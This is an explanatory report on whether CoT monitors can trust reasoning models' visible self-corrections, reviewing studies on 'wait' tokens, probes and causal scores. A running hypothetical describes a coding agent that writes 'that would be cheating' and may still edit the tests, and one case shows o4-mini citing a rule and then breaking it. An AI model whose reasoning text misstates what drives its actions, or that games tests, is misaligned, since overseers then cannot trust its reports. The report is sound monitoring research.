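# Can safety monitors trust a reasoning model's visible changes of mind?

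## What are the two readings of a model's visible change of mind?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action. Traces often contain visible revisions, which are passages where the model doubts, retracts or replaces something it wrote a few lines earlier. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that these passages often open with "wait" or "alternatively". Revisions matter for safety because some developers use a monitor, either a second model or a person, to check traces for misbehaviour, and the monitor has to judge how much to trust each revision.

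For example, a user might ask a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to repair a function so that it passes a set of automatic tests. The agent's trace reads, "I could edit the tests. Wait, that would be cheating. I will fix the function." Editing the tests would be reward hacking, earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The last two sentences of the trace are a retraction, a visible revision that renounces a forbidden or dishonest plan.

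On the intention reading, the retraction reflects a change in the internal state that controls the agent's output. On the token-policy reading, the agent writes the retraction because training rewarded traces with similar sentences, whether or not the retraction matches what determines the output.

### How a model writes a trace, and what training rewards

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process formally. At step t, the state is the question plus all the output so far, s_t = (q; o_1, …, o_{t−1}). The model's policy, π(o_t | s_t), gives a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one token and adds it to the state, and this repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches its token limit. So after "I could edit the tests", the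 word "Wait" was one of thousands of candidates. Another draw might have produced "First", and the rest of the trace would have been different.

Reinforcement learning shifts these probabilities. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, and it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

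DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of outputs for each question, 16 in this case, and compares them with one another. Output i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage, so a "wait" that contributed nothing to a correct trace gets as much credit as the step that found the answer.

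Over many samples, the algorithm reinforces wording that raises the chance of reward at the point where the model writes it. A token that makes no difference to the score appears in failures as well as successes, so the updates to its probability roughly cancel. The reinforcement of "wait" is therefore probably not random. But the reward doesn't depend on how the phrase helps. It might help through its meaning, by giving the model a few more steps, or because the model tends to follow it with a check. And because a network uses the same parameters everywhere, a phrase that helps in hard algebra can also appear where it has no use.

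### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also made visible revision famous. DeepSeek took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned mainly to continue text, and applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, an intermediate version was working on an equation with nested square roots. After squaring to get a fourth-degree polynomial, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and started over.

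DeepSeek presented this as reasoning that had emerged by itself, and supported the claim with word counts. Ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

This may be less sudden than it sounds. Around step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the cap on output length, and responses immediately grew much longer. Longer responses contain more of most words, so length alone may explain some of the spike. Liu and colleagues add that the GRPO objective divides by output length, so longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token and training favours them over short ones. They also ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, on 500 competition problems and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" ("Wait,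 I'm overthinking", in one response). The trained model reflected more often, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model was pretrained on a significant volume of reasoning-trace data.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest history of the word "wait". It examines 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that rarely wrote "wait". Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Where the word became common, models had usually picked it up from training data. OLMo-3,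 an open model with public checkpoints from each training stage, wrote it 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after a middle stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13, although a different recipe from the same base model did not multiply it.

So a model can get much better at mathematics, and can correct itself, without the phrase. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of DeepSeek's method in which the model showed complex self-correction but never used "aha" phrasing. These results don't show what "wait" does in a model that uses it, but they do mean that the word's frequency is poor evidence of what the model learned from reinforcement learning.

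Some of the reasoning traces' style is deliberate. For DeepSeek-R1, the more polished counterpart of R1-Zero, human annotators rewrote traces in a conversational, first-person style, and a language model rewrote more of them to match. DeepSeek says it did this because users find such traces more engaging, but concedes that the style may invite unwarranted trust and that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". That remark is about R1, not R1-Zero, but DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train a family of smaller models.

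Training can also make revision more frequent when the reward is for something else. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) rewarded traces for covering the evidence and for reasoning from evidence towards an explanation. Backtracking also increased, though the reward included no term for it.

### What each reading claims

In this report, an "intention" is an internal state that persists, controls action and responds to reasons. This functional definition does not require settling whether models are conscious.

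For the coding agent, persistence means that the state is still there twenty commands later, after the first repair has failed. A language model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text so far and the activations (the numbers inside the network) it computes from that text, so a state persists when later steps keep recovering it from these. Control means that the agent would act differently if someone altered the state. Responding to reasons separates an intention from a reflex. If the user explains that the tests themselves are wrong and asks for new ones, the state should change and the agent should edit the tests, but merely rephrasing the request should not change the state.

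The two readings lead to different predictions. On the intention reading, the agent will repair the function and leave the test file alone, even if the repair turns out to be hard. If it does go back to the tests, that should be because something changed its reasons. On the token-policy reading, the retraction alone is no basis for a prediction, because what the agent does next depends on which actions training rewarded. If the scoring detected edited tests, the agent will probably fix the function. If the scoring only counted passing tests, the agent may write "that would be cheating" and then edit them anyway, because nothing in training made its actions match its words.

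A single run in which the agent fixes the function fits both accounts. The difference between them shows only over many runs, and mostly in situations unlike those in training.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) make the most forceful statement near the token-policy side in *Position*. They argue that a person who says "aha" is marking a sudden internal change, while a model has no such internal state, because its next pass differs from the previous one only by one more token in the context. They are right about the context, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The network can compute a stable representation of a plan from the preceding text, and the same computation produces the probability of "wait". Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in the activations just before "wait" that raise or lower the word's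 probability. Intervening on many of these features changed the kind of reasoning that followed, for instance towards starting over or double-checking. This is evidence of an internal state tied to the word, though that state falls well short of an intention to leave the tests alone.

The two readings can both be true, because the token-policy reading is about where the phrase came from and the intention reading is about what the phrase is connected to now. Everything a trained network does comes from training, so the fact that training rewarded the phrase cannot by itself show that no intention is present. If a model were trained on long coding tasks in which hidden checks gave zero to any run that touched the tests, a policy that kept track of "the tests are off limits" through hundreds of steps would outscore one that merely said so. Reward would then have produced the kind of state that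 the definition of intention requires. Reward could also produce the phrase without the state. The two sides disagree about whether the phrase and the state stay together once the conditions of training are gone.

### Four ways the sentence could relate to the action

The retraction might reflect a change that had already happened in the network. In that case, the agent's activations would already have favoured fixing the function by the time it wrote "Wait". Or writing the retraction might cause the change. The agent would have been on course to edit the tests until the words "that would be cheating" entered the context and every later step was conditioned on them. A third possibility is that the words help only by prompting more computation. Each extra token gives the network another pass in which to locate the bug, and an agent that has found the bug has less need to edit the tests. If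 so, filler text would have worked as well. Finally, the retraction might neither reflect a change nor help cause one.

An experimenter could cut the retraction out and make the agent act at once, or put unrelated text of the same length in its place. Idealised somewhat, the results would be these:

| What the retraction does | Cut it out | Replace it with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a change already made | Agent still fixes the function | Agent still fixes the function |
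| Brings the change about | Agent edits the tests more often | Agent edits the tests more often |
| Prompts more computation | Agent edits the tests more often | Agent still fixes the function |
| Does nothing | No difference | No difference |

The first and last rows look alike because in both, the retraction is what researchers call a decorative step, one with little or no causal effect on the output. A monitor would still want to treat them very differently, since a report can be accurate without causing anything. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence from before the word "Wait" that shows whether the network's internal state already predicted the action, and whether the retraction tends to appear when that state is present and not when it is absent. Experiments that only delete or swap text will not reveal this difference. Researchers have run many such experiments, and Kou and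 colleagues list findings on both sides.

The intention reading needs one of the first two rows to hold, along with a state that lasts. The third row has a serious case behind it. Kambhampati and colleagues describe small models trained on mazes together with the record of a standard search algorithm solving each one. When every maze came with the record of a different maze, accuracy stayed high. It dipped only when training mixed matching and mismatched records. In a second experiment, on question answering, Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on wrong intermediate steps with right answers did better than models fine-tuned on right steps. They suggest viewing a trace as a learned addition to the prompt: some extra text PA such that, for a task T,

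P(model solves T given T + PA) > P(model solves T given T alone).

The inequality can hold even if PA means nothing. PA may still have to be a particular string rather than any filler, but in either case a reader would learn nothing from what it appears to say. However, both experiments trained models on traces whose content was useless, which would encourage a model to ignore content. They show that meaning is unnecessary, but not whether a model that learned from ordinary English, where "that would be cheating" tends to come before not cheating, ignores it.

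The answer may differ between revisions, even within a single trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. A "wait" before the jump can help produce it, while one after it revisits an answer the model has already reached and can hardly have caused that answer. The coding agent's retraction could be either kind, and the wording would be the same.

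## How often does a written revision change the answer?

The most direct way to test a revision is to compare the model's answers before and after it. Researchers have mostly done this in mathematics, where a program can mark every answer right or wrong. In these studies the answer seldom changes. This seems to favour the token-policy reading, though an answer can stay the same for several reasons, some of which are compatible with the revision having affected the model's reasoning.

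### Revisions after the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through a trace and then keep writing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this extra text. They ran eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 traces from each model. A language model marked every line that proposed a candidate answer. People checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%.

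Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. It can also change a right answer to a wrong one, or one wrong answer to another. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and the corrective share was mostly below 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although they made more errors on the hard ones.

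Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even less benefit in the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and another open reasoning model, QwQ, write after an initial answer. R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little.

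Elsewhere in the traces, R1 did sometimes change its approach after finding an error. In one geometry problem, it calculated a triangle's area as 81, although the problem gave the area of one part of that triangle as 288. R1 then wrote that the coordinates it had used were only for drawing the figure, and started over. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of revision, in which the model identifies the cause of an error before changing course, was much rarer than simple checking.

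The researchers also tried to induce corrections. They took 62 traces in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each one off just after that answer. Then they prompted the model, with instructions and examples, to look for causes, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model got 43 of the 62 right, so these models could often repair errors that their usual checks had not fixed. However, all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the experiment cannot show how many right answers the same prompt would have overturned.

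Kang and colleagues tested whether training on more examples of correction would make models repair their wrong answers more often, and found no clear difference. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on five versions of a dataset of traces for about 6,000 problems. In one version, every trace corrected a wrong answer at some point. In another, every trace only confirmed a right one, and the other three versions mixed the two kinds. Across the versions, the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

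Training on traces with more reflection of any kind raised scores. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on traces with one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, improving their first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points while increasing the contribution of later reflections by 0.3 and 0.1. This fits the token-policy reading fairly well, since the small models learned to write revisions without getting much better at repairing mistakes.

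### Changes of approach along the way

Kang and colleagues left out every "wait" before the first candidate answer, when a revision has the most left to change. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the trace. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. At each of 20 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), they sampled eight responses per problem at each of four temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. They collected more than a million traces, including some from larger Qwen and Llama models trained on mathematics. GPT-4o then judged whether each trace contained a shift, which required both an explicit cue such as "wait" and a real change of strategy.

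Only 6.31% of traces contained a shift, and shifts did not become more frequent with training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in traces without one, but this gap largely reflects which task the shifts came from. About five in six came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

Mathematics alone gives a fairer comparison. Traces with a shift were right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for traces without one. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, traces with a shift were still about 8 points less accurate. In crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate, but with the same control the difference could easily be due to chance. Their results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to use because they report its shift rate in mathematics as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

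Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, got a more favourable result. They compared 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, about half of them reasoning models, on six benchmarks of text and image problems. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces for nine behaviours, including self-correction, which here means revising any earlier step or claim. For each behaviour b they computed its lift:

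Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of responses from reasoning models and 3–15% of responses from other models. Its lift was 12.4 points in language models and 20.1 points in models that also read images. Expressions of doubt were also far more common in reasoning models, but their lift was negative (−13.9 and −16.1 points, respectively). The behaviours that reasoning training makes much more common are therefore not the ones that best predict a right answer, a mismatch Nyandwi and colleagues call the Amplification-Lift Gap.

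Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was among the best predictors, with a lift of almost 80 points in language models. That figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o had the correct answer while labelling and may have been more likely to label a model's confidence as justified when the answer was right.

A behaviour can also become common for reasons largely unrelated to how useful each instance is. In the controlled experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning matched each problem to the reasoning pattern that suited it, so the share of traces using a pattern depended on the mix of problems in the training set. Backtracking may have become common partly for this reason.

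The two large studies seem to conflict. Nyandwi and colleagues also sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B. In its reasoning mode, traces with self-correction were about 27 points more accurate than traces without it on the same problem. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made a similar comparison and found that traces with a change of strategy were 8 points less accurate. The different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since correcting a sign error counts as self-correction but not as a change of strategy. The models also differ. Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics by only 4 points, to 35%, so a new strategy may often have been no better than the one it replaced.

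Both comparisons may also be biased because models tend to revise when something has gone wrong, which can make revisions look harmful even if they help. It would be better to compare only traces that contain something to repair. Nyandwi and colleagues did this with traces in which GPT-4o had found at least one reasoning failure. Among those, accuracy was 39 points higher in traces with self-correction than in those without. This is still a correlation, but it is the best evidence in either study that some revisions do what they appear to do.

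The benefit of self-correction may be smaller in stronger models. In one model family tested on visual mathematics, the lift from self-correction fell from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 points at 32 billion, although the largest reasoning model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses. Stronger models make fewer errors, so they have less to correct. More of their corrections may also be habitual, and the lift alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

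d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro inserted the revision themselves, querying their model a second time with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. The gain was under half a percentage point on crosswords and negligible on Rush Hour. So revision text can change answers, at least in mathematics. But the other cues they tried all had much the same meaning, so we can't tell whether the meaning mattered or whether any prompt for more computation would have worked.

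### Measuring the effect of a single step

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun et al., 2026) introduces the True Thinking Score, which estimates how much a single sentence, s, affects the model's confidence in its final answer, y*.

The procedure starts with a finished trace. The researchers take the sentence s and everything before it, which they call the context, C. They make an altered sentence, s′, by adding a small random offset, between −3 and 3, to the numbers in s. If s contains no numbers, they delete it. They also make an altered context, C′, by changing the numbers in all the earlier sentences. This gives four versions of the trace, with the sentence and the context each either original or altered. They end every version right after the sentence, append "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives to y*. The score averages two differences:

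TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

The first difference tests whether the model needs the sentence when the earlier text is intact, and the second tests whether the sentence can lead the model to the answer when that text is damaged.

Suppose a trace solves a problem and then solves it again by another method. With the context intact, altering the second solution might lower the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93, because the first solution still supports the answer. With the context damaged, the same alteration might lower it from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. Testing only the intact trace would show just the 0.02 drop, so the second solution would seem to have almost no effect on the model's confidence.

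Zhao and colleagues applied the score to three small reasoning models. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On AIME problems, its steps had a mean score of about 0.03. Only 6.4% of the steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

The 2.3% includes only steps that strongly affect the answer both when the rest of the trace is intact and when it is damaged. Neither difference can be larger than 1, so a step can average more than 0.7 only if both differences are above 0.4. A second solution that the model never needed but could rely on completely would score only 0.5, because its differences would be 0 with the rest of the trace intact and 1 with the rest damaged. Many of the other 97.7% of steps could therefore still contribute to the answer.

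The score also depends on when it is measured. Early in a hard problem, the model may give the right answer almost no probability whichever version it reads, so a sentence that sets up the correct equation could score close to zero even if everything after it depends on that equation. Zhao and colleagues did find higher average scores later in the trace, and they acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways.

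The low scores of some self-checks are harder to explain away. In one example, the model has to find the side length of an equal-sided octagon made by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. It derives 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.142 and rounds this to 4.14. It then writes "Wait" and repeats the calculation with √2 ≈ 1.41421356, getting 4.1421356, which again rounds to 4.14. Every sentence in this check scored below 0.005.

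With the original trace, a low score is expected, because the check only repeats a number already there. But the score also covers the damaged trace. If the altered text before "Wait" put the side at 5.14 inches, the check would still arrive at 4.14, and a model that used the check would have a reason to prefer 4.14. For self-checks with scores close to zero, Zhao and colleagues found that damaging the earlier text could always turn a right answer into a wrong one. The correct check was still in the trace, but the model answered as if it were absent.

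About 12% of the Qwen model's self-checking steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Most self-checks scored higher, but 0.005 is a very low threshold. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations during ignored checks recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of cases. In those cases, the check contained usable information that the model had not used.

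### Does a check that changes nothing do no work?

The value of checking an answer depends on how often it corrects wrong answers, not on how often it changes answers overall. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it, because the second sum could have caught a mistake in the first.

The figure of under 2% is a poor measure of how often reflection corrects a wrong answer, because it includes reflections that started from a right answer and had nothing to correct. If a trace corrects its answer once and then confirms it five times, only one of its six reflections counts as corrective.

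Another experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a better estimate. They trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced a candidate answer, and compared the results with those of complete traces. Dividing the accuracy lost by the error rate of the stopped traces gives the net share of wrong answers that the later text would have repaired:

| Problem set | Accuracy when stopped | Accuracy of full trace | Wrong answers repaired, net |
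|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |
| Average | 80.9% | 84.7% | 20% |

These percentages are probably a little high. The average loss of 3.8 points is larger than the 1.4 to 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues measured directly for their eight models, so the detector may have stopped some traces before they reached a real answer. The later text still seems to correct about a fifth of the wrong answers overall, and perhaps half on the easiest set. That makes it a more useful check than the 2% figure suggests, but it misses about four errors in five, so an unchanged answer is not strong evidence that the answer is correct.

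Redundancy can also hide a step's effect on the answer. If a trace supports its answer in two independent ways, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so each seems to have no effect even though removing both would change the answer. Zhao and colleagues designed the second half of their score for this case, and it catches some steps that simple deletion would miss. But the score still gives a redundant step at most 0.5. The test also changes only the numbers in the earlier text and leaves the method of solution intact, so if the model can recover the answer from that method, the step being tested will again seem to have no effect.

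The model also did not write the edited trace. A model rarely writes a string of inconsistent numbers and then a correct check without mentioning the inconsistency. If the octagon model had written 5.14 and then calculated 4.14, it might have pointed out the mismatch and looked for the mistake. The test prevents this by asking for the result immediately, so it shows only that the check had no immediate effect, not that it would never have had one.

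Letting the model continue creates the opposite problem, because it may correct the altered step and reach the same answer, making a step it really used look unnecessary. Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ten problems, replacing steps with incompatible alternatives and letting the model rewrite the rest. The average estimated necessity was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is not directly comparable with a mean True Thinking Score of 0.03, since the models, problems and formulas differ, but it suggests that how much text counts as "decorative" depends heavily on the test.

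Editing the text also cannot show whether a revision accurately reflects a change that had already happened in the network. Detecting that requires probes, which are small classifiers that read information from the model's activations.

### From mathematics to misconduct

Under Kang and colleagues' method, the coding agent that considers editing the tests and then decides to fix the function would count as having changed its answer, because its first and last plans differ. Every retraction would count as a change in the same way, so the finding that over 90% of reflections leave the answer unchanged has no direct counterpart here. It is still uncertain whether the agent then does what it wrote.

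Mathematics leaves little room for that kind of gap. When Kang and colleagues prepared their training data, they cut off successful traces at a candidate answer and had the model respond. The response differed from the candidate in less than 0.5% of cases. But the model only had to copy a number it had just written, whereas the coding agent has to keep to its plan through many commands while the test file remains editable.

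When a program rewards correct answers, training gives the model some incentive to make its answers match its revisions, because a successful correction earns more reward than a failed one. A coding task scored only on passing tests provides no such incentive, which would make retractions less reliable than corrections in mathematics.

Revisions about whether an action is acceptable could influence the outcome more than mathematical checks do. A mathematical check is often redundant because the trace already contains the calculation. The sentence "that would be cheating" may be the only text that rules out editing the tests, so the agent's later steps could depend on it more than they would on a second calculation. There is also a reason to expect less influence, and results from mathematics cannot show which consideration is stronger.

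It is also unclear how to edit a retraction. It usually contains no numbers, so the True Thinking Score procedure would delete it. For a set of commonsense questions, Zhao and colleagues instead had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of each step, such as one saying that train stations, rather than bookstores, are designed to sell books. The scores were again mostly low, so the pattern is not limited to arithmetic. But a false version of the agent's sentence might read "that would be allowed". If the agent then edited the tests, it might be acting on the false permission, and the experimenter would not know whether the original sentence had been preventing the edit.

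In a post on the forum LessWrong about their work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues ask whether a model could write that it will follow safety rules without that statement affecting what it does. They leave the question to future research.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave models an open-ended task with explicit rules, then had them reflect and try again. Reflection raised every model's pass rate, but in 85% of 567 reflection attempts, the model repeated the same category of failure. Reasoning models improved no more than the others. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned in its reasoning the rule against copying existing test items, then chose an existing item anyway. This was probably a lapse, not deception, but anyone who had read only the sentence about the rule would have expected the model to follow it.

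## What happens inside the model when it writes "wait"?

To find out whether a revision reflects a change that has already happened in the network, researchers need to estimate which answer the model would most likely give before and after the revision. They do this by reading the model's activations or by interrupting the trace and making the model answer.

### Estimating the answer partway through

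*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. All the questions were multiple choice with four options.

The first method uses a probe to predict R1's final answer, whether right or wrong, from its activations partway through a trace. The researchers recorded activations from completed traces, so they knew which letter the model had finally chosen, and cut the traces at random points to train the probe. The probe weights and combines the activations of all tokens up to the cut, then outputs a probability for each of A, B, C and D. Running it after every step shows how the model's apparent preference develops. The weighted probe predicted 88% of answers, while a simpler one that read one token at a time predicted only 32%, close to chance, so the network apparently doesn't represent its answer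 at every token.

In forced answering, which needs no classifier, the researchers cut the trace short, insert text that ends the reasoning and begins an answer, and record the probability the model gives to each answer letter.

For comparison, a monitor (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the same partial trace and named the answer the text leaned towards, or gave "N/A" if there was no clear lean. When the probe and the forced answer both identify the final choice but the monitor can't, the model has a preference that its text does not reveal. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

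### Recall questions and science questions

On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% confidence as soon as the question ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

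On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast using the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. A difference near zero means that the answer becomes readable in the text about as fast as in the activations. For R1, the difference fell from 0.417 on MMLU-Redux to 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell by only about half, from 0.435 to 0.227.

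Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (fine-tuned on R1's outputs) started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. The small model seems to have needed reasoning that R1 didn't need.

### Do revisions appear when the answer is in doubt?

Gemini also marked each step in which the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. Boppana and colleagues then separated the MMLU-Redux traces in which the probe started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. For R1, these 215 of 522 traces contained 2.0 revisions per hundred steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 5.3 in the high-probe traces and 9.6 in the others.

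Traces with a settled answer still contained revisions, at a little under half the usual rate for R1 and a little over half for GPT-OSS. Those revisions look the most like habit. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says revisions occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's estimate. The study also compared whole traces, so a hard question could lower the probe's confidence and increase the number of revisions without any single revision matching a change in the preferred answer.

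A stricter test is whether reconsiderations happen close to shifts in the probability of the model's leading answer. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a 20% change in that probability between consecutive steps, and looked for reconsiderations within a window of the next ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as otherwise. For GPT-OSS, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts and appeared in 35% of windows without a shift.

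On GPQA-Diamond, the relationship disappeared for R1 and, if anything, reversed for GPT-OSS. In the opposite direction, revisions did little or nothing to predict later shifts for R1 on either set, though they sometimes came before shifts for GPT-OSS. Many of these results changed substantially with the size of the window and the threshold for a shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local pattern.

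The null result on GPQA-Diamond is a problem for the intention reading, because R1's text otherwise tracked its activations best on these questions. Measurement error may partly explain the result. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, and average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was only 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. Some of that drop is expected when the answer forms late, but a probe trained on other questions may also miss real shifts or register false ones. A revision on a hard problem can also correct an intermediate step, such as a wrong reaction mechanism, long before the correction affects the choice between A and D. These revisions may therefore still have reflected some internal change, but the result doesn't support the claim that they reported a change of answer.

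In at least one trace, the probe's prediction did change along with the text. The question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. R1 first reasoned as if the language were Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the corresponding answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 corrected its reasoning to account for the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. The trace also shows that R1's answer can still change after the probe reaches 90% confidence.

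### "Wait" before and after the jump

The distinction that *Oops, Wait* draws between a "wait" before the answer's probability jumps and one after it rests on a form of forced answering. The researchers interrupted traces at many points and computed the probability of the correct answer one digit at a time:

P(a | trace so far) = ∏ P(d_t | earlier digits, trace so far)

The jump was the point where the average of the next four measurements exceeded the average of the previous four by the most. A "wait" typically introduced an alternative or an objection before the jump and a double-check after it.

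They compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples and s1.1-32B on about 1,000 reasoning traces. The s1.1 model wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often before the jump, but each such "wait" in R1-32B was about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. A thousand examples were apparently enough to teach s1.1 to write "wait", but much less effective at teaching it when to do so. This is close to what the token-policy reading predicts for s1.1.

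The R1-32B result is harder to interpret. Every trace has a largest rise somewhere, and a common word will often come shortly before it by coincidence. The researchers describe their analyses as correlational, but they also ran a test in which they prevented the models from writing a group of words associated with wrong answers, including "wait" and "alternatively". Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and rose from 70.2% to 71.2% for s1.1. The group included ordinary words such as "if", so "wait" may not explain the drop.

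A revision's position in the trace is not enough to show whether the model had already settled on an answer. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) used a model to score the severity of backtracking in 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. In the last twentieth of each trace for the 2024 problems, 4–5% of segments in correct traces contained at least moderate backtracking, compared with 21–25% in wrong ones. Late revisions in the wrong traces often came in clusters, which looks more like a model that never settled on an answer than one routinely checking a settled answer. The first moderate backtrack usually came earlier in correct traces, at about 2,000 words, compared with about 3,000 in wrong ones.

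### What pushes the model towards "wait"

Predicting when a revision will appear is easier than finding out what causes it. Troitskii and colleagues looked for causes in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. They decomposed its activations into 32,768 features, which are patterns that recur across many texts. For each feature j, they estimated how much the total probability of "wait", M, would fall if they set the feature to zero just before the word:

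m_j = M(x) − M(x with f_j = 0)

They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Then they amplified or reversed each one while the model continued working on a problem about finding three primes that add up to 100. Adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it writes is called steering.

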